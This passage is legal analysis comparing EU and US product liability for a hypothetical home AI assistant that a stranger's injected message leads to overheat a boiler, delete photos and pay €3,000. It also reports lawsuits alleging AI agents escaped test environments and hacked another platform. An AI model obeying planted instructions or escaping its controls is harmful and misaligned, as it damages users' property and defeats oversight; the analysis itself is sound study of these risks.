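### The fire, the photos and the €3,000

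Article 6 of the European Union's directive limits compensation to losses resulting from death or personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive does not cover other losses, even if a defect plainly caused them.

The fire damage is the simplest of the three losses. A must pay for repairs to the home and for the financial losses that follow from the damage, such as hotel bills while the family cannot live there. If the household's insurer has already paid, it can take over the claim, so A may face a company with its own fire experts.

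The PLD excludes damage to the defective product itself, so it does not require A to replace the household's assistant. The boiler normally counts as other property. But if the boiler's manufacturer had authorized the connection to A's assistant, the assistant would be a component of the boiler. The PLD would then not cover the boiler, though its manufacturer would probably be liable alongside A for the rest of the fire damage. Under recital 18, making the boiler technically compatible does not count as authorization.

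The photos count as destroyed data. A owes the cost of recovering them, but under recital 20 there is no financial loss if the family can restore them from a backup at no cost. If the photos are gone for good, they have almost no market value to compensate. Their value is sentimental, and the PLD compensates non-material losses only as far as national law does. A household could therefore win its case and receive very little. The PLD does at least drop the 1985 directive's exclusion of property damage below €500.

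The €3,000 is a pure economic loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Under recital 24, such a loss does not by itself trigger liability. The household might argue that its bank balance is data and that the assistant corrupted it, but the bank's records accurately show a payment that took place.

The line between covered and uncovered losses can be arbitrary. Suppose the household owns €3,000 in cryptocurrency. If the assistant deletes the only copy of the key, the PLD arguably covers the loss because it results from destroyed data, but the PLD does not cover the same loss if the assistant sends the coins to the stranger.

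The table shows how the same rules apply to some other losses.

| Loss | Compensated under the PLD? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The fire destroys a laptop used for home and work | Yes | The directive excludes property only if its use is exclusively professional |
| The assistant deletes client files from that laptop | No | Any professional use excludes data |
| The assistant sends the family's tax documents to a stranger | No | A leak neither destroys nor corrupts the data |
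| The assistant publishes private messages, and their author develops a depressive illness | Possibly | Medically recognized psychological damage is a personal injury |
| An agent damages a company's machines | No | Only natural persons can claim |

Most attackers want data or money, so the PLD does not cover the usual results of prompt injection. The EchoLeak flaw, for example, exposed confidential documents but did not destroy them. Gray Swan's benchmark includes data theft, deletion and unwanted payments, but the PLD covers only the deletion of private data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French AI news site, also concludes that the PLD will not require companies selling agents under their own brand to compensate for lost money. Extortion may be an exception. If an attacker gets the assistant to encrypt the family's files, the data is corrupted in any ordinary sense, and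 the household could argue that a ransom is a cost of restoring it.

Lawmakers often exclude pure economic loss because one event can cause it to an unlimited number of people. A power cut, for example, may cost thousands of businesses a day's sales. That reason applies only weakly to the €3,000, which one household lost directly and can prove with a bank statement.

### Company A, company B or both

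A is liable as the manufacturer of the whole product, including for any defective component it built in. B is also liable if its model is a defective component that made the assistant defective. The household can claim the full amount from either company, though it cannot collect twice. Being able to claim from B matters most if A is a small company that goes bankrupt after many claims. The PLD allows member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers, but does not require them to.

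If B is outside the EU, the household can claim compensation from B's importer or its authorized representative for product safety. These rules were designed for physical goods, and a model that A reaches over the internet may have no obvious importer. But large developers often have a European subsidiary. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, for instance, name an Irish company as the provider for residents of the European Economic Area.

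B's best defense is Article 11(1)(f), under which a component maker is not liable if it proves that the product's defect "is attributable to the design of that product" or to the product manufacturer's instructions. B would argue that it sold a language model, published how often attacks on the model succeed, and did not tell anyone to let the model run a boiler without a temperature limit.

A would answer that the boiler overheated because B's model followed a stranger's instructions. The article does not settle what happens when a weak component and a poor design both contribute. If B escaped liability whenever a better design could have contained the fault, component makers would hardly ever pay, since a careful manufacturer can guard against most faulty parts. But language models are so well known for following strangers' instructions that anyone who connects one to a boiler should plan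 for it. B therefore probably has the better argument about the fire, unless it advertised the model as safe for controlling household devices unsupervised.

B's position is weaker in the case of the false pharmacy message, because summarizing text is an ordinary use of a language model and no known design would have let A rule out the error. B could still argue that its model was not defective, because every competitor's model can make such errors too.

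The 10-year limit in Article 17 applies to claims against either company. It starts when the company places the product on the market, and ordinary updates do not restart it. If A sells an assistant in June 2028 and it causes a fire in July 2038, the PLD gives the household no claim, even if A could still have sent an update. The household must also sue within three years of when it knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable.

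### When someone fine-tunes the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, usually on a small set of examples. Under Article 8(2), a company becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service.

Product safety rules determine which changes are substantial. Where they set no threshold, a change is substantial under the PLD if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests would probably qualify, but training it to write more politely normally would not.

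The company that fine-tuned the model can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part it did not affect. Someone who replaces a car's engine can show that the brakes were already faulty, but a model has no such separate parts, and fine-tuning it for one task can change its behavior in others. The company's best evidence would probably be injection tests that gave the same results before and after the fine-tuning.

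B may also be liable. Its control over a product includes modifications that it authorizes, so if B sells fine-tuning as a service and A uses it, the change arguably stays within B's control. If so, B could not argue in its defense that the defect arose later. The position is less certain for a developer that publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download. A license to modify the model looks like consent, but courts will probably hesitate to read it that way, because the developer would then be liable for changes made by people it has never heard of.

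### The attacker's part and the victim's part

The stranger who sent the message is liable to the household under national law. But A remains liable in full under Article 13(1), so A rather than the household bears the risk that the stranger cannot be found or cannot pay. A can try to recover the money from him afterwards.

The household's own fault can reduce its compensation. Suppose A warned its customers on Wednesday to disconnect their boilers, and the owner read the warning but did nothing before the fire on Saturday. If a court put a quarter of the responsibility on the owner, A would pay €30,000 of the €40,000. Recital 55 gives the example of someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage.

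Article 13(2) also covers the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible. If a teenager jailbreaks the assistant and the pipes freeze, A could try to reduce the parents' claim on that basis.

### What the terms of service can change

Under Article 15, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person under the PLD. This also applies to free products that a company supplies as part of its business. A clause making users responsible for everything the assistant does would therefore not defeat the claim for the fire.

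Such clauses are common. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the November 2025 consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT. Two people coded each service's terms separately, and an adjudicator resolved their differences. All six services disclaimed warranties and gave no assurance of accuracy or performance, whether or not the customer paid. They also made users solely responsible for outputs, although users cannot inspect or control the model. Pandit and colleagues consider the terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law. Even an ineffective clause can harm customers by persuading them not to claim.

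OpenAI's European terms leave consumers' statutory rights intact and state that the company does not limit its liability where that would be unlawful. For business users, an addendum caps OpenAI's total liability at the greater of $100 and the fees paid in the previous 12 months. It also requires them to indemnify OpenAI, or cover its costs, when third parties bring claims over their use of the service. The addendum shows how a supplier can pass the cost on, although separate terms apply to developers who build products on OpenAI's models, as A would.

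Suppose B's contract with A contains similar clauses, A pays B €200,000 a year, and the attack burns 100 homes, causing €40,000 of damage to each. If the households sue A, it owes €4 million and can recover at most €200,000 from B. If they sue B, B pays and then claims the money back from A under the indemnity. Either way, the households are compensated and A bears nearly all the cost, although only B can retrain the model.

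National law may not enforce every such clause, and a large A could negotiate better terms. The PLD expressly protects a manufacturer's advance agreement not to seek reimbursement from a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software. The legislature wanted to protect innovation by small software firms. The injured person can still sue the supplier.

### Open-source models

The PLD does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a model and A builds it into the assistant, A is liable for the model's defects and the volunteer is not, so the household can sue only A.

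The exclusion ends if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data and uses it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies when a company gives away a model's parameters to attract customers to its paid services. Many such models may not qualify as open source anyway. Recital 14 describes software whose source code is openly shared and that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, whereas some developers publish the parameters but restrict their use.

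### Other ways to recover the money and the data

The PLD leaves other claims intact, so the household can still try to recover the €3,000. It could start with its contract with A, because an assistant that pays strangers is not what A promised. Contract law commonly compensates financial loss, though the details vary by country and A's terms may limit the claim as far as consumer law allows. OpenAI, under its European consumer terms, accepts responsibility for loss it causes if the loss was reasonably foreseeable when the customer agreed to the terms. Theft by prompt injection seems foreseeable, given how much OpenAI has published about it. But the terms also exclude events beyond OpenAI's reasonable control, and a company could describe a stranger's attack that way.

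The household could also turn to its bank, since EU payment law generally requires banks to refund payments the customer did not authorize. The bank would reply that the household had authorized the assistant to pay its bills. Banks have already begun to protect themselves. According to *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026), the American bank JPMorgan Chase said in October 2026 that it was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts. ActuIA reports that the bank also warned customers they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

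Under national fault law, the household would have to show that A's carelessness caused the loss. That seems possible here, because A let the assistant pay a new recipient without asking the owner. But not every country compensates the loss. French law in principle covers any loss caused by fault. German law mainly protects interests such as health and property, and usually compensates pure economic loss only if the defendant acted deliberately or broke a law meant to protect the victim. It is an open question whether the Cyber Resilience Act is such a law.

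*Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that these differences and the cost of proof keep people from bringing valid claims. The argument is convincing for a loss of €3,000, since an expert report on the assistant could cost more. A collective action on behalf of many households would spread the cost, and the PLD leaves that option open.

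Leaked data is easier to deal with. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to compensation for financial and non-material damage from a breach of its rules. A leak does not prove a breach, because the regulation requires only appropriate security. But in a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice held that the organization responsible for the data must prove that its security measures were appropriate. It also held that fear of misuse can count as damage. If the assistant forwarded the family's tax documents, A would have to explain why it had relied on the model's judgment to keep them private.

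### The AI Liability Directive and the dispute over reviving it

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to address the difficulty of fault-based claims. *EU AI Liability Directive*, a note by the law firm Wiggin, quotes the Commission's reasoning that victims have to prove a wrongful act or omission, and that AI's complexity, autonomy and opacity can make this very hard. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's page tracking the proposal, the directive would have created a rebuttable presumption of causality and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

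The proposal would have made a fault-based claim for the €3,000 easier to prove, but national law would still have determined which losses could be compensated, so a household in Germany could have failed anyway. The proposal's disclosure rule would probably not have applied to the home assistant, which is unlikely to be a high-risk system.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing a lack of agreement. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. A 2024 study for the legal affairs committee had instead recommended wider rules that would also cover general-purpose AI and other software. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the legal affairs committee voted by a large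 majority in December not to challenge the withdrawal in court.

The dispute resumed after AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" in a plenary debate on 22 October. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm, as the maker of an exploding phone charger is, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. She also argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026).

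Commissioner Jozef Síkela told Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive, but that national governments were very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He also pointed to the AI Act and the PLD, which cover some aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued in an interview that its fines punish companies without compensating victims, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove.

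Benifei's objection addresses Kokalari's argument about the rulebook but not her concern about competitiveness. Van Sparrentak's comparison is less apt, because the PLD already treats an assistant that burns down a house much like a charger that does. Her point about testing is better. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, also says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when AI companies' experiments cause harm. If an agent under test breaks into a company's servers, the company has to rely on national law, because the PLD protects only natural persons.

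## How would a US court judge the same product?

A US court would probably also hold company A liable for the fire. In many states, though, the household would have to show how A could have built a safer assistant. That is easy for the boiler, which needed only a temperature limit. It is much harder if the household complains that the model follows strangers' instructions, because nobody knows how to build a model that never does.

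Suppose A sells the same assistant in the United States, where the stranger's message causes $40,000 of fire damage, deletes the photos and costs the household $3,000. The outcome depends on the state, since product liability is mostly state law. Courts often draw on the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute (ALI) sets out what it takes the law to be. The ALI is a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, so a Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Courts are split between the tests in the second and third editions.

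### What an ordinary consumer expects

Section 402A of the Restatement (Second), from 1965, makes a seller liable for physical harm caused by a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller took all possible care. Under the section's official comments, a product meets this test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer with the community's common knowledge would expect. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, explains that most cases at the time concerned individual items with manufacturing flaws, such as a Coca-Cola bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack.

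Under this consumer expectations test, the household does not have to say how A should have built the assistant. Nobody who buys a home assistant expects a stranger's email to overheat the boiler, so the household's claim over the fire is strong.

The test is close to the one in the European PLD, but it depends on what consumers actually expect rather than what they are entitled to expect. Under the comments to section 402A, good whiskey is not defective just because it makes people drunk, since everyone knows that it does. If most people know by 2028 that assistants sometimes obey strangers, A could argue that its product was no more dangerous than they expected. That argument might defeat a claim over a misleading summary, but it should not defeat the claim over the fire, because people can know that software is easily fooled without expecting it to cause a house fire.

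Courts also hesitate to use the test for complex products. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a driver claimed that her car's wheel and floor gave way in a collision and crushed her ankles. The California Supreme Court held that juries may rely on consumer expectations only where everyday experience tells people how safe a product should be, and that her case did not qualify. A would argue that everyday experience also doesn't tell people how well a language model should resist planted instructions. The household would answer that its complaint is about a dangerously hot boiler, which anyone can judge.

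### A safer design that the manufacturer could have used

As more claimants challenged whole designs instead of single faulty items, courts began to weigh a design's risks against its benefits. Section 2(b) of the Restatement (Third), from 1998, sets out a demanding version of this risk-utility test. A design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and not using it made the product not reasonably safe.

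The household therefore has to prove that a feasible design would have prevented the harm. If no such design existed, the claim usually fails, no matter how much the danger surprised the household. In the EU, the development risk defense does not excuse a known danger that nobody could remove, but under section 2(b) A may win without a defense because nobody could remove it.

A would therefore want the jury to think of the alternative as a model that never follows a planted instruction. It could call experts to explain Pant and colleagues' proof that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee this.

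The household can propose a different alternative, because section 2(b) covers the design of the whole product and requires only that the risk could have been "reduced or avoided". Examples include a temperature limit in the thermostat, a 30-day delay before deletions become permanent, or the owner's approval for payments to new recipients. The household does not need a prototype, because the official comments accept an expert's testimony that A could have adopted the design in practice.

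The costs and benefits are easy to weigh for the boiler. Suppose A has sold 100,000 assistants, the limit costs $2 per assistant, and without it the attack burns 100 homes, causing $40,000 of damage to each. The limit would cost $200,000 and prevent $4 million of damage, not counting injuries.

The household could also argue that A should have bought a more resistant model. Gray Swan's benchmark showed large differences between developers, so such an alternative may well exist, but the household has to prove that it would have made a difference in this case. Models do not respond identically every time, so an expert could run the stranger's message through both models many times. If A's model follows it in a fraction *p* of the runs and the alternative in a smaller fraction *q*, the chance that the alternative would have spared this household is at least

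1 − *q*/*p*.

A civil claimant normally has to show that the alternative model would more likely than not have prevented the harm, so an alternative that cuts the success rate by more than half is enough. With *p* at 90% and *q* at 30%, the chance that it would have prevented the harm is at least 67%. With *q* at 60%, that chance cannot be more than 44%, and the household would lose on this point even though the alternative is clearly safer. American courts have used similar arithmetic in cases about chemicals that raise the risk of a disease.

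The argument is harder to make when the only alternative is to leave out a feature. In *Linegar v. Armour of America* (1990), a Missouri state trooper died after a bullet entered his side, which his protective vest did not cover. Other vests covered more of the body but were less comfortable and restricted movement more. A federal appeals court held that the vest was not defective. A manufacturer could similarly argue that an assistant that reads no messages is a different product from the one its customers wanted.

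An assistant that reads messages but does not control the boiler is still recognizably the same product, so the household can reasonably propose it as an alternative. The patient who received the false message about a medicine would probably lose under section 2(b), because A cannot rule out such errors without giving up useful summaries. The official comments make an exception for designs so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person would sell them, such as an exploding cigar, but an assistant that summarizes the morning's mail is too useful to fall under it.

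Sharkey reports that the strict requirement of an alternative design "has not been widely adopted", although most courts use some form of risk-utility test. The differences between large states matter a great deal here:

- **Texas** requires a safer alternative by statute. It must have been economically and technologically feasible when the product left the manufacturer's control, and must not substantially impair the product's usefulness.
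- **California** lets a claimant use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.
- **Florida** kept the consumer expectations test. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), its Supreme Court refused to make claimants prove an alternative design.

The patient who received the false medical advice would therefore have a better chance in Miami or San Francisco than in Houston.

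American courts also usually judge a design by what was possible at the time of sale. If a much more resistant model appears in 2029, an assistant sold in 2028 does not become defective because A failed to install it. Sharkey notes that the Restatement (Third) recognizes a duty to warn of substantial risks that a seller discovers later. But it generally imposes no duty to recall or improve a product unless the government orders a recall or the seller has started one. The PLD is much stricter with a manufacturer that can still send updates.

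### Products that nobody can make safe

Comment k to section 402A seems at first to describe A's position exactly. It covers "unavoidably unsafe" products, which nobody can make safe for their ordinary use with existing knowledge. Its example is the Pasteur treatment for rabies. The treatment could have very serious side effects, but untreated rabies leads to a terrible death. A seller who prepares such a product properly and gives a proper warning is not strictly liable.

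Courts have mostly limited this rule to prescription drugs, vaccines and medical devices. Even if a court extended it to software, A would have to show that the assistant, not just the model, was unavoidably unsafe, and the danger to the boiler was easily avoidable. The comment also applies to products whose benefits justify the risk, and the convenience of not having to walk to the thermostat is a small benefit compared with preventing rabies. Company B, which makes the model, could argue more plausibly that its product's weakness is unavoidable, but it would still have to warn A about it.

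Legislatures can change the law when a danger is known but unavoidable, as they did for blood. In *Cunningham v. MacNeal Memorial Hospital* (1970), the Illinois Supreme Court held a hospital strictly liable for a transfusion that gave a patient hepatitis, although no test could detect the virus. Mr Justice Burton reached the same result in England three decades later. But the Illinois legislature reversed *Cunningham* within about a year, and nearly every American state now protects suppliers of blood from strict liability. Legislatures could do the same for AI developers, although few people would consider a home assistant as necessary as a transfusion.

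### Warnings

A product can also be defective because the manufacturer failed to give a reasonable warning about a foreseeable risk. A has little excuse for saying nothing about prompt injection, but the household must show that a warning would have prevented the harm. It would have to persuade the jury that it would have read the warning and disconnected the boiler. In Florida, for example, someone who never read the label usually cannot base a claim on what it left out.

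A warning would not fully protect A either. According to the comments on the Restatement (Third), a warning is no substitute for a safer design that the manufacturer could reasonably have adopted. A warning could still help A in a state that relies on consumer expectations, because it may change what buyers expect.

### The stranger's crime

A would argue that the stranger was responsible for the fire. A third person's crime sometimes relieves a defendant of liability, particularly if nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI has made a similar argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told a federal court it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn.

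That argument is much weaker for prompt injection. Under the Restatement (Second), a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct negligent. A lock maker cannot escape liability for a useless lock by blaming the burglar. Attackers' messages are the reason an assistant needs protection, and they are plainly foreseeable. In the Florida case, by contrast, the criminal was the product's user, so much depends on what he wrote to ChatGPT.

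The crime may still reduce what the household receives. In many states a defendant pays only its own share of the fault, and some of those states let the jury assign a share to a criminal whom nobody has found. If a jury put 60% of the fault on the stranger, A would pay $16,000 of the $40,000. Other states do not let a careless company reduce its share by blaming a deliberate crime it should have prevented. The PLD does not allow this either, so A would pay in full.

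### The $3,000 and the photos

The household would probably not recover the $3,000 through product liability. Section 402A covers physical harm to people and property, and American tort law generally leaves purely financial losses to contract. The reasoning is that a buyer and a seller can agree on who bears such a loss and set the price accordingly. That reasoning is not very convincing when the buyer is a consumer who clicked "accept" on terms nobody could negotiate.

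The household could sue for breach of warranty, but sellers can often exclude or limit warranties in their terms. If A had advertised the assistant as safe with money, a state consumer protection law might offer a better claim. Federal law also limits consumers' losses from unauthorized electronic transfers, though the bank would probably raise the same objection as in Europe.

Compensation for the photos is less certain than in Europe, where the PLD expressly covers destroyed data. American courts have disagreed about whether data is property that someone can physically damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), an insurance case, a federal appeals court held that data was not tangible property. Even if the household won, it might receive as little as in Europe.

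### Whether the assistant is a product at all

Strict liability applies to products, which American courts have traditionally treated differently from services and information. The most discussed ruling on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months on the Character.AI app talking to chatbots that imitated fictional characters. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service and that its output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

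Judge Conway let most of the claims proceed. In earlier cases she reviewed, courts had refused to treat ideas, words and images as products but had accepted claims about an app's design. A Florida court, for example, had treated Lyft's app as a product because the claim was that the app distracted a driver, not that its content was harmful. Garcia objected both to what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide and to the app's design, citing missing age checks, missing tools for reporting problems, and characters made to imitate human mannerisms. The judge held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

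Commentators have read the ruling differently. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents Garcia, concludes that the company's language model is a product and that its output is not protected speech. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says the ruling confirms that courts are extending design-based liability to standalone AI systems. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* keeps to the judge's narrower wording about the app's design.

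The narrower reading is more accurate. Judge Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, but she did not rule that it wasn't. She also had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not consider any evidence from Google about how it had addressed its employees' early concerns. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Other courts may find the ruling persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

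A would have trouble using the distinction for the fire, because the household is complaining about a command the assistant sent to a boiler, not an idea it expressed. The false medical summary is harder to classify. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the information in the book was not a product. The European *Krone* judgment on a newspaper's health advice is similar. But the American court suggested that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed to produce, and a summary that presents a stranger's claim as the pharmacy's advice has arguably failed in that way.

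Sharkey would avoid such distinctions by asking whether a claim concerns risks of grave and widespread harm, and considers AI a product because it can cause such harm. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that social media companies mass-produce a platform for billions of people rather than providing an individual human service to each customer. That reasoning fits A's assistant well.

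The ruling in *Garcia* also bears on company B. Google was a defendant because, according to the complaint, the app's model originated at Google and ran on Google's cloud. Judge Conway explained that under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product and this integration made the product defective. She held that Garcia had alleged enough against Google.

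On the second ground, B would probably not be liable for the fire if it only rented A the standard model, but it might be if its engineers had helped A connect the model to the boiler. On the first ground, the household would have to show that the model itself was defective, which under section 2(b) means proving that B could reasonably have built a better one. A competitor's more resistant model would be the obvious evidence.

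### The cases against OpenAI

*Raine v. OpenAI* is the case that comes closest to testing AI design in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 for strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. They rely on the consumer expectations test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

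According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This is a well-chosen alternative, because a company can hardly call a measure unfeasible if it uses it elsewhere. OpenAI denies liability and has argued that the teenager misused the product by getting around its safeguards. If a court accepts that, manufacturers could use the same argument against users who jailbreak an assistant, though it would not help against a household that merely received an email.

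*Raine* has not reached a verdict. It is part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California proceeding that brings similar suits before one judge. The National Law Review reports that the court combined twelve cases in February 2026. By 1 December the proceeding had 33 cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

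Federal courts have not settled the matter either. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April, Judge Richard Seeborg let *Lyons v. OpenAI* continue alongside a related state case. He ruled on which court should hear the claims, not on whether ChatGPT is defective.

No reported American lawsuit appears to ask a court whether susceptibility to prompt injection makes a product defective. Some newer cases come close because they concern agents that act against their users' or makers' wishes. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also mention "rogue" agents, and Iowa has a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

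In November, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments in July and hacked another company's platform. The groups want a court order against the companies, not compensation. Such a case can change what developers do without the court deciding what counts as a defective design.

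### A case for the older rule

Some legal scholars argue for returning to section 402A, properly understood, in software cases. They are concerned about the Restatement (Third), which defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the intended design and holds the manufacturer liable for it regardless of how much care it took.

Comparing a product's behavior with what its maker intended works for an airbag. The manufacturer intends it to inflate when sensors detect certain forces, so if it does that and a passenger is still hurt, it has not malfunctioned. AI developers often state a safety measure as a goal instead, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any crash or harmful output then departs from what the developer intended. On this argument, the developer would be strictly liable every time a safety measure failed, however good it was, and could face more liability for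 adding one than for leaving it out.

If B had trained its model to ignore planted instructions, for instance, every successful injection would be a malfunction, while a competitor that had never tried to train its model this way could say that it was working as intended.

The proposed remedy is to define a malfunction by the product's performance, so that a product is defective if it performs more dangerously than consumers expect. Adequately warned consumers do not expect a safety measure to work every time, so an occasional failure would not be enough for liability.

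The problem may be smaller than this suggests, because a court could treat the model B built, with its particular parameters, as the design, and the training goal as only what B hoped to achieve. Every copy of the model would then match its design, and the household would have to challenge that design under section 2(b).

The remedy also relies heavily on warnings. If B could lower consumers' expectations by publishing a high failure rate, it might be better protected in court selling a poor model with an honest label than a good model with a vague one. Still, the older rule would give sensible results for the home assistant. Consumers might accept that the assistant is sometimes fooled, but even a well-informed buyer would not expect the result to be a house fire.

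### Attempts to write new rules

The American Law Institute (ALI) began a project on civil liability for artificial intelligence in 2024. It is drafting *Principles*, which recommend what the law should be, because courts have decided too few AI cases for it to restate existing law. The *Principles* would not bind courts or legislatures, but ALI texts have shaped product liability for sixty years.

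Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would remove the uncertainty that *Garcia* left. Injured people could sue developers over unreasonable designs and inadequate warnings, as could state and federal attorneys general. The design claim largely follows section 2(b), so a claimant would normally need to show a reasonable alternative design. The bill counts financial injury as harm, which could let the household recover the $3,000. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

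Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A could not tell a California jury that the assistant decided on its own to delete the photos. The law matters most when no attacker is involved, because then a company has nobody else to blame. The household still has to prove its claim, and A can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that others, including the stranger, were at fault.

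### The same facts in the EU and the United States

| Question | EU, under the PLD | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the household have to show a safer design? | No, although a court may consider what was feasible | Yes in some states, including Texas. In California, A may have to justify its design |
| Does A pay for the fire? | Yes, in full | Probably, but in some states the stranger's share of the fault reduces the amount |
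| Does A pay for the deleted photos? | Yes, but often very little | Uncertain, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
| Does A pay back the $3,000? | Not under the PLD | Generally not under product liability law |
| Is A liable for the false medical summary? | Disputed | Probably not where the patient must prove a safer design |
| Must A keep up with better defenses after the sale? | Largely, while it can still send updates | Usually not, though it may have to warn customers |
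| Can A argue that nobody can make a model immune? | This does not establish the development risk defense | Yes, but the argument fails if a safer design of the whole assistant was feasible |

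## Do these rules give companies a reason to invest in alignment?

Liability gives company A a good reason to pay for cheap precautions, such as a temperature limit or a confirmation step. It gives A and company B a much weaker reason to fund research to make the model itself behave better. A company gains financially from such research mainly if it would otherwise have to pay for the harm the research prevents, and the law leaves much of that harm uncompensated.

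### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

Many economists regard tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, mainly as a way to keep down the combined cost of accidents and precautions, as the Berkman Klein Center's *Legal Theory* explains. That cost is

x + p(x)h,

where x is what a company spends on precautions, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h is the harm an accident does.

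Under strict liability, the company pays for both the precautions and the harm, so the choice that costs the company least also costs society least. Under a fault-based rule such as negligence, a court decides which precautions were worth their cost. The company pays for the harm only if it skipped one of those precautions, so it does better to take them all. The victims then bear the harm that remains. In theory, both rules therefore lead companies to take every worthwhile precaution that courts check.

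Strict liability and negligence create different incentives for behavior that courts do not check. The classic example, from Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), is how much people engage in a risky activity. A court will ask whether a driver was careful, but rarely whether the trip was worth making. Guerra points out in *Sharing Residual Liability* that someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. Only strict liability makes drivers take this added risk into account.

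William Landes and Richard Posner developed this theory further in the 1980s. As a judge in a 1990 chemical spill case, Posner wrote that strict liability, unlike negligence, gives companies an incentive to experiment with other ways of preventing accidents when more care would be futile. But he refused to apply strict liability in that case because ordinary care would have prevented the spill.

Courts also barely check companies' research into safer models. A court can see that A left out a temperature limit, because such limits exist and have a price. It can hardly decide how much A should have spent looking for a training method that nobody had found, or whether A would have found one.

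### A worked example

Suppose one company makes both a home assistant and the model inside it. The figures here are invented. The company has a million users, who each face €20 of expected harm a year, or €20 million in total. A confirmation step before risky actions costs €4 per user a year and halves the harm.

Both rules give the company a reason to add the confirmation step. Under the fault-like rule, a court would call the company careless for leaving it out. Under strict liability, adding it costs the company €4 million a year and saves €10 million in compensation.

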